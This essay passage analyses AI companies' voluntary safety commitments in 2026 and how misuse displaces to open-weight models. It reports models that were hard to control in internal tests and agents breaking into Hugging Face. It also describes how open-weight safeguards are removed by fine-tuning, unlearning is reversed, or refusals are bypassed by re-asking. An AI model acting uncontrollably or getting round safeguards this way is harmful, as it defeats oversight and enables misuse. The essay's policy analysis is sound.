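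Governments still rely on companies' voluntary safety promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

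### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent behaviour and relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators and drew on published documents, test results and a questionnaire that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

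| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute isn't a neutral judge. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised in October 2025 to call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company could take great care over misuse and still lose marks on both. But these are two of 37 indicators, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between a C+ and an F. A bigger weakness is that the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed.

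Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and some cited their competitors' behaviour. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", yet these four companies received the four highest grades. A company that never promised to pause has no such pledge to weaken, so judging developers only by their broken promises would favour some of the least careful.

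### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company couldn't keep the risk below those levels. Because competitors made the promise together, each company should have been less afraid of being the only one to stop.

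The promise to publish a framework was easy to check, and many companies kept it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's by early 2026. Other companies signed but did little. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both made the commitments in Seoul, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging each of them to publish a full framework. Lack of technical means is a poor excuse, since writing a policy requires no scientific breakthrough. The institute says Z.ai leaves the matter to government guidance, which suggests that the company does little more than the law requires.

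### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise to pause is harder to judge because it matters only when a company has a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards. Anthropic's version has the best-documented history. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

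Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build the classifiers that now guard against biological and chemical weapons. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible. When a launch can't go ahead without a safeguard, the people who want the launch have a reason to want the safeguard too, and a deadline for finishing it that a general desire to be careful would not create.

Anthropic also relaxed some of its requirements. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that frequent tests had crowded out better ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

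Anthropic activated ASL-3 that same month. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a jailbreak. The argument is reasonable, but its timing suggests the company was also adjusting the standard to what it could meet. Other revisions made the policy stricter, for example by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

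#### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as an unconditional promise, and Williams and Freund confirm that it did not lower any existing safeguards. But security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model's weights became only a recommendation.

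Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The well-meaning leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race could reason the same way. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

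Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. It often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some of the strongest protections might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest of the report's security levels as "currently not possible".

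Technical limits can explain why a company would withdraw a promise to build such protections, but not why it would withdraw a promise to pause. A company can always pause, and the pause was meant for when the safeguards weren't ready. Fear of falling behind is a better explanation, and Anthropic itself gives it. This is some of the clearest evidence that competition can change a decision at a company with relatively strong safety commitments.

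Outsiders can't tell from this decision whether Anthropic chose profit over safety. The company says that a pause would also have been bad for the public, and either a desire for revenue or a belief that the world needs Anthropic at the frontier could have led it to the same decision.

#### The competitor clauses

Anthropic replaced the pause with commitments that bind it only if its rivals behave in a stated way. They appear in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

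| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has, or will soon have, such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' overall safety, and to delay if necessary |
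| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would dramatically speed up AI progress. A model could help a novice make a biological weapon long before it reached that level. Below that level, protection against misuse depends on Anthropic's promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections and to copy better safeguards when they are affordable.

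The promise about a lead follows the logic of the race model, in which a company that is further ahead can take more safety precautions. The promise to match careful rivals resembles the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, but it is fragile. If Anthropic and three rivals have highly capable models and one rival takes no care, the promise does not require Anthropic to delay, however careful the other two are.

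Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. That may well be the most likely situation, given how close the leading companies are and how many companies received failing grades from the institute's reviewers. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". It also decides for itself which situation it is in, often with little information about its rivals.

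#### Did Anthropic break its promise?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, argued that the company had always been free to revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression of Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast".

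According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a broader exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. This exception was in a footnote, and many people who had read about the promise to pause presumably never saw it.

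Some critics therefore accused Anthropic of having made the promise look more binding than it was. The Future of Life Institute called on the company to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. The critics have a good case that Anthropic broke the spirit of the promise, but Anthropic can reasonably reply that it kept to the letter, since it withdrew the commitment openly before the commitment required it to stop. The distinction hardly matters to someone worried about misuse, because a promise gives little protection if the company can withdraw it when it expects the promise to become expensive to keep.

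Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI policy, at first reacted negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because the admission could have forced it to add very costly safeguards or stop. Version 3.0 instead requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only internally, and a "roadmap" of safety goals.

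They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing its most capable models. The collective-action argument is a weak excuse for leaving these out. A board vote, for example, takes too little time for any rival to overtake Anthropic.

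Anthropic sets the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and judges its own progress, but it appears to have taken at least one of them seriously. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as effective as all the participants in its bounty programme combined, though it had only "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers. The work directly concerns misuse, and no law required it. But Anthropic didn't have to delay a product to do it, so it is little evidence of what the company would do if safety and a launch conflicted.

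### Rival-release clauses at other companies

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025. Under the revised version, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

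Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of some safety measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, used the test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a dangerous model could be acceptable if people could already get the same help elsewhere.

Clauses like these let the least careful developer influence everyone else's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards rate 2. OpenAI could then drop to 3 and still keep a promise to stay above the rival. OpenAI's other conditions are stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The case for lowering safeguards depends on how easily attackers can switch to the rival, which OpenAI would have to estimate while losing customers.

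FAR.AI's tests showed that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept strong protections while xAI and DeepSeek sold models that were much easier to jailbreak. It is debatable whether any of those models counted as a high-risk system under OpenAI's clause, but a company that wanted to cut its safeguards could have used them as an excuse.

Goodwill may be part of the reason companies have kept their classifiers. Reputation is another, because to drop them OpenAI would have had to announce that it was weakening its protections against weapons. Classifiers are also little burden now, so their survival doesn't show that a company would keep a safeguard that delayed its products by months.

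### Delays in 2026

Anthropic faced that more expensive kind of choice soon after it went public on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion and that critics expected the listing to test its commitment to safety.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic might wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others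 from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If the new model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $780 million in sales. Better security for model weights is also directly relevant to misuse.

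No law required the delay, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it, so the most likely explanations are goodwill and concern for reputation. Anthropic had reason to worry about its reputation. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day of the listing, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared a few days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

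The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company, so the rise was worth around $70 billion, or about 90 times the estimated loss of sales. If investors reward caution this generously, a company doesn't need goodwill to be cautious. But the delay may not have caused the rise, because some investors may have been buying shares on rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic also couldn't have known how the market would react. The delay is therefore reasonable evidence of goodwill, though weaker than if the shares had fallen.

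In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times somebody forces its decision in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

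### Models that companies withheld

The US government imposed some of the restrictions on AI models in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. These restrictions are not evidence that the companies restrained themselves voluntarily.

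A better example of voluntary restraint is Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at cyberattack. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, published only six weeks earlier, no longer mentioned cyber operations. The old policy had never made them a formal category either, and listed them only as an ability that Anthropic was assessing. The company therefore seems to have held back a valuable product when its policy did not specifically require it to, soon after withdrawing its promise to pause. Developers can evidently be more cautious than their promises suggest, as well as less cautious.

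By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models that they hadn't released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

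Technical limits are the simplest explanation for holding these models back. Even a company that cared only about profit would hesitate to sell a product it couldn't control, for fear of scandals and lawsuits. A company also gives up less than it seems to by keeping a model internal, because it can still use it. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and gained a lot of publicity. A withheld model can also help its developer build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model keeps it from criminals who would have used the public version, but it doesn't prevent the model from being stolen.

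### Staff concern and resignations

Some of the people Mills interviewed, including employees, feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought their leaders were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed training a recent model for security reasons.

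Employees' fears are better evidence than outsiders' suspicions because employees can see things that outsiders can't, such as who wins an argument about a launch date. But two dozen anonymous sources may not be typical of companies with thousands of staff, and they were predicting what executives would do. They also worried mainly about AI that people can't control, so their fears are only indirect evidence of how the companies handle misuse.

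In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but *Fortune* reported after his departure that the team had never received anything close to that. Unlike most safety promises, this one set a numerical target, and OpenAI apparently missed it when other teams wanted the same chips.

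Anthropic, which Leike then joined, has since lost people for similar reasons. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its listing. Some argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, spoke at the protest outside its offices.

Resignations give a one-sided picture of a company's safety work, because employees who are satisfied with it seldom make news by staying. Resignations may also reduce internal opposition to the next risky launch if the most worried employees are the ones who leave.

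Amodei is counting on competition to improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, though governments were also pressuring them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety while building frontier models makes its rivals race harder to build powerful AI.

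Competition for staff could offset some of the commercial disadvantage of keeping safety promises, since a company that breaks them may lose engineers to one that keeps them. But this works only while a more careful employer is hiring, as Anthropic was when Leike left OpenAI. A researcher who now thinks Anthropic is too reckless may find no more careful frontier developer to join, and could then punish the company only by leaving the field or joining protests against it.

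## If one developer refuses, does the harmful use move to another?

If one company refuses an attacker, the attacker may turn to another company's model. Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked crime moves elsewhere. In the formula *d × s × b × n*, displacement determines *n*, the share of blocked attackers who don't succeed elsewhere.

### A formula for displacement

Suppose a developer receives a share *m* of all harmful attempts and blocks a fraction *b* of them. A fraction *r* of the people it blocks try once more with another tool, which is *c* times as effective for their purpose and blocks a fraction *b′* of attempts. If every attempt on the developer's own model would have succeeded without safeguards, the safeguards reduce the share of all attempts that succeed by

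*m* × *b* × (1 − *r* × *c* × (1 − *b′*)).

The part in the outer brackets is *n*. With *m* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.9, the developer stops 36 of every 100 attempts. If 80% of the people it stops try another tool, about 29 of those 36 attempts continue.

| Share who try elsewhere (*r*) | What they find | Fall in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 36 points |
| 0.8 | An equally effective tool with no safeguards | 7.2 points |
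| 0.8 | A tool half as effective with no safeguards | 21.6 points |
| 0.8 | An equally effective tool that blocks 90% | 33.1 points |

Refusing achieves nothing only if everyone who is blocked tries again with an equally good tool that has no safeguards. The table also shows that one company's safeguards prevent nearly five times as much misuse when the alternative tool blocks 90% of attempts as when it blocks none.

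Real attackers can try more than one alternative. Suppose they first try the equally effective tool that blocks 90%, and those who fail there turn to an unguarded tool that is half as effective. The fall is then about 20 points instead of 33.1, so a single weak tool can undo much of what several careful companies achieve.

Testers have measured *b* fairly well for the leading models, though only against their own attacks. *b′* is close to zero for an open-weight model when the user is skilled. There are good measurements of *c* for cyberattacks but poor ones for biology. Hardly anything is known about *m* and *r*, because a developer can't see how many attackers use other models or where people go after it bans them.

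### How good the alternatives are

Open-weight models are the most important alternative, because an attacker can run one without being monitored. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, compared them with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. A complete attack on one network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Most open-weight models in 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

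It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models lagged by around three months in general ability in October 2025, and it put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, puts the lag in cyber skills at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

A lag in months doesn't measure *c*, how much less an attacker can do with the older capability, but test scores give a rough idea of it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a test built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model tries to turn a flaw into a working attack, and its score depends on how much control it gains. CAISI also gave the models hacking puzzles like those used in competitions. The two governments' institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese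 company Moonshot AI, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the scores from Z.ai's own tests of its next model, GLM-5.3.

The last column below shows the formula's result for *m* = 0.4, *b* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, assuming that the alternative has no safeguards and that *c* equals the ratio of the scores.

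| Open-weight model | Test | Its score | Leading closed models | Ratio | Fall in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% | 0.37 | 25 points |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% | 0.56 | 20 points |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 | 19 points |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 | 36 points |
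| GLM-5.3 (August) | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% | 0.70 | 16 points |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 1.01 | 7 points |

The ratios are crude, since an attack that stops at step 17 may be worthless, or a human hacker may be able to finish it. But they vary enough that no single *c* fits all of cyberattack. By August 2026, open models had caught up at finding flaws, at least in Z.ai's own tests, but were still well behind at exploiting them.

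The target also matters. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own once someone gave it access to the network. Against such a target, *c* may be close to 1 even if the open model is far behind on ExploitBench. A leading developer's refusal therefore does more to protect a browser used by millions of people than a dentist's office with old software.

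Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who can profit from many cheap attempts could therefore make about 45 with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. But running the largest open models privately takes a lot of hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which fill about 750 gigabytes of memory even in a compressed format. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped to write, argues that the risk from the very largest models is therefore concentrated among attackers with substantial resources. However, people can rent the computers, which weakens this barrier.

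In biology the gap may be smaller still. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical lab knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If those scores reflected real usefulness to an attacker, *c* would have been close to 1, and OpenAI, the careful developer, would itself have supplied one of the alternatives. But a written test can't establish that someone could carry out the work, and the best closed models have improved a great deal since.

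### How easily attackers can remove safeguards

Attackers who want an open-weight model without refusals rarely need to retrain it themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. It concludes that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so developers can only hope to make this take a lot of work.

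Getting around a model's safeguards currently takes little work. Some developers use "unlearning", which means training a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge. Researchers have reversed this by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers only had to ask again a few times.

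GLM-5.2 was somewhat better protected. CAISI found that it refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added a publicly available jailbreak. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack but stated no malicious purpose. So *b′* may be well above zero for users who state such a purpose, but it is about zero for users competent enough to leave it out.

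Filtering the training data is the main exception. In the formula, it lowers *c* and leaves *b′* unchanged. But Casper and colleagues contrast successful experiments in biology with an attempt on gpt-oss, where filtering was ineffective, and they suspect that the results depend heavily on how a developer does the filtering.

### Do blocked users switch?

Companies' reports on banned accounts contain some evidence on *r*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of groups that appeared to use several AI models. One was a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban. It was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI also banned Chinese-language accounts that were planning to automate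 phishing with DeepSeek, and confirmed that it had disrupted a group that Anthropic had also reported. By February 2026, OpenAI was warning that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

None of this is direct evidence of displacement, because these groups were using several tools at once and nobody has published a count of what banned users do next. But a group that already has accounts with three companies loses little when one closes its account, so *r* is probably high for professionals. The Russian group's return also shows that people may come back to the same company under another name.

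Users who lose access can also get back in by stealing someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who stole keys to AI services from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack further victims.

Some evidence points the other way. Google investigated Xanthorox, a service sold on criminal markets as an independent AI model, and found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models. If free open-weight models had been just as good for crime, the sellers would have had little reason to use jailbroken commercial ones. They evidently thought *c* was below 1, at least at the time.

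Anthropic also reports that only one case of the misuse it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That case was distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. The rest involved weaker Claude models. Anthropic partly credits the extra safeguards on the stronger models, but attackers may also have had no access to them, or Anthropic may have failed to notice the misuse. If the safeguards did push criminals towards weaker models, that is also displacement, but it left the criminals with less capable models.

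Whether people who are refused turn to another tool presumably depends largely on their motivation. A spy who is paid to finish a job by a deadline will look for another tool. Many of the people who used Grok to undress strangers were copying something they had just seen on their screens, and fewer of them would have installed software to do it. Safeguards on popular products may therefore prevent much casual abuse while barely hindering an intelligence agency. Terrorists could fall anywhere between these two groups, and there are too few cases to say where.

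The clearest recorded switch was by the victim of an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and Hugging Face wanted help investigating. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that safeguards prevented American models from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The formula doesn't account for the fact that refusals can send defenders as well as attackers to other models, and that defenders may have less time to find one.

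### Buying time

A refusal can postpone the harm even if every attacker eventually finds an equally good tool. The delay helps if someone uses it to make the attack harder. This was the reasoning behind the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and said it had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

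Rivals caught up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen. By late July, four closed models that anyone could buy had completed The Last Ones, although the public versions had safeguards that the testers' versions lacked. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai's tests seem to give slightly higher scores than CAISI's. On this measure, defenders had four to five months before a similarly skilled model was due to become available without any controls.

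Suppose that defenders with early access repair 10% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. After four months 66% of the flaws would be left, after seven months 48%, and after ten months 35%. If the frontier's lead over open models shrinks from ten months to four, attackers would therefore find almost twice as many flaws. Restraint still helps, but it helps less as open models get closer to the frontier.

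Repairing a flaw also doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed the repair. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw is, so the programmers' head start can end up helping criminals if updates arrive slowly.

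Z.ai also gave defenders some time. It deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and when the model proved very good at this, the company withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because a developer can still change its plans after the first stage. But in the example above, two weeks would be enough to repair only about 5% of the flaws, and Z.ai acknowledged, according to Axios, that it would have no control over the model once the weights were released. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this skilled would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His concern is reasonable, although he had a commercial interest in raising it.

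Withholding a model may also slow the development of rival models. Distilling a model requires seeing its answers, so restricting access makes copying harder and may lengthen the company's lead. The size of this effect is unknown. GLM-5.3 became better at hacking largely through training in environments that Z.ai had built, which a rival can do without help from Anthropic.

Delay is a stronger reason for restraint in cybersecurity than in biology. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to every customer. Vaccines and better ventilation take years, so four months of warning about a biological capability would help much less. To prevent an attack with a pathogen, a company's restraint would probably have to keep *c* low for a long time.

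### When the customer is a government

Companies sometimes refuse customers who have broken no law. Whether military work counts as misuse depends on one's political views, but it is unusually easy to see whether this work moves to another developer after one refuses it, because governments announce some of their contracts.

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google was one of its contractors. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, some resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

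The project continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that did not share Google's objections to military work, became its best-known supplier and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of it. Google gradually returned to military work. It took a share of a large military cloud-computing contract in 2022 and dropped the pledge about weapons from its principles in February 2025. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each received a Defense Department contract for AI work worth up to $200 million.

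The goodwill in this case came largely from the staff. It changed a decision, may have delayed the project a little, and spared Google's engineers from work they objected to, but there is little sign that it changed what the military could eventually do. A government is close to the worst case in the formula because it has strong reasons to try elsewhere, doesn't have to hide, and can pay another company to build whatever is missing.

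The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department in 2026 began in a similar way. Anthropic was willing to serve the military but rejected the department's demand to allow use for "all lawful purposes", because it wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for the military's classified networks. xAI had already accepted the department's terms.

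Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and did not settle whether the government's actions were legal. Neither could have made the military buy from Anthropic on the company's terms, since a customer is free to choose another supplier.

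Displacement was faster here than with Maven. Replacing Claude still took some effort, because the administration gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, then *b′* was not zero, and Anthropic's refusal may have helped by making the issue so public that OpenAI had to address it. Outsiders can't verify how strict the limits are, but the department accepted them just after rejecting Anthropic's, which is a reason to suspect that OpenAI's are looser.

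The two cases suggest that refusing a government works only if all the capable suppliers refuse, or if the publicity changes the rules for everyone. A single company's refusal is more likely to stop a criminal, who has less money and has to avoid attention.

### Developers who give their tools away

Most open-source developers have no customers to refuse. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, David Gray Widder, Dawn Nafus, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb (2022) interviewed contributors to an open-source tool for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The developers knew that others could use such tools to make pornography of women without their consent.

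Three beliefs shaped what the developers thought they could do about harmful uses. They believed that anyone should be free to run open-source software for any purpose, that technology is neutral and the user is responsible for what happens, and that the technology was inevitable, so somebody else would build it if they didn't. The last belief is the excuse that made people more selfish in Bartling and Özdemir's experiment. These developers had no shareholders, so commercial pressure is evidently not the only thing that can stop good intentions from changing a decision.

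Deepfakes in general may well have been inevitable, since several groups were working on them, but that argument is less convincing for a particular tool. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the software is hard to install and nobody on the forum will help. Even a volunteer project can decide how easy its software is to use and whose questions to answer. In the formula, making the software harder to use and refusing to help lower *c* for amateurs, though not for a skilled programmer who can change the code.

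Some developers have instead tried to use licences, which set the conditions under which people may copy and use a model. Several widely used licences forbid particular harms. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, prohibited using the model to exploit or harm children. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have nevertheless become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. People who make such images are already committing a serious crime, so a licence is unlikely to deter them.

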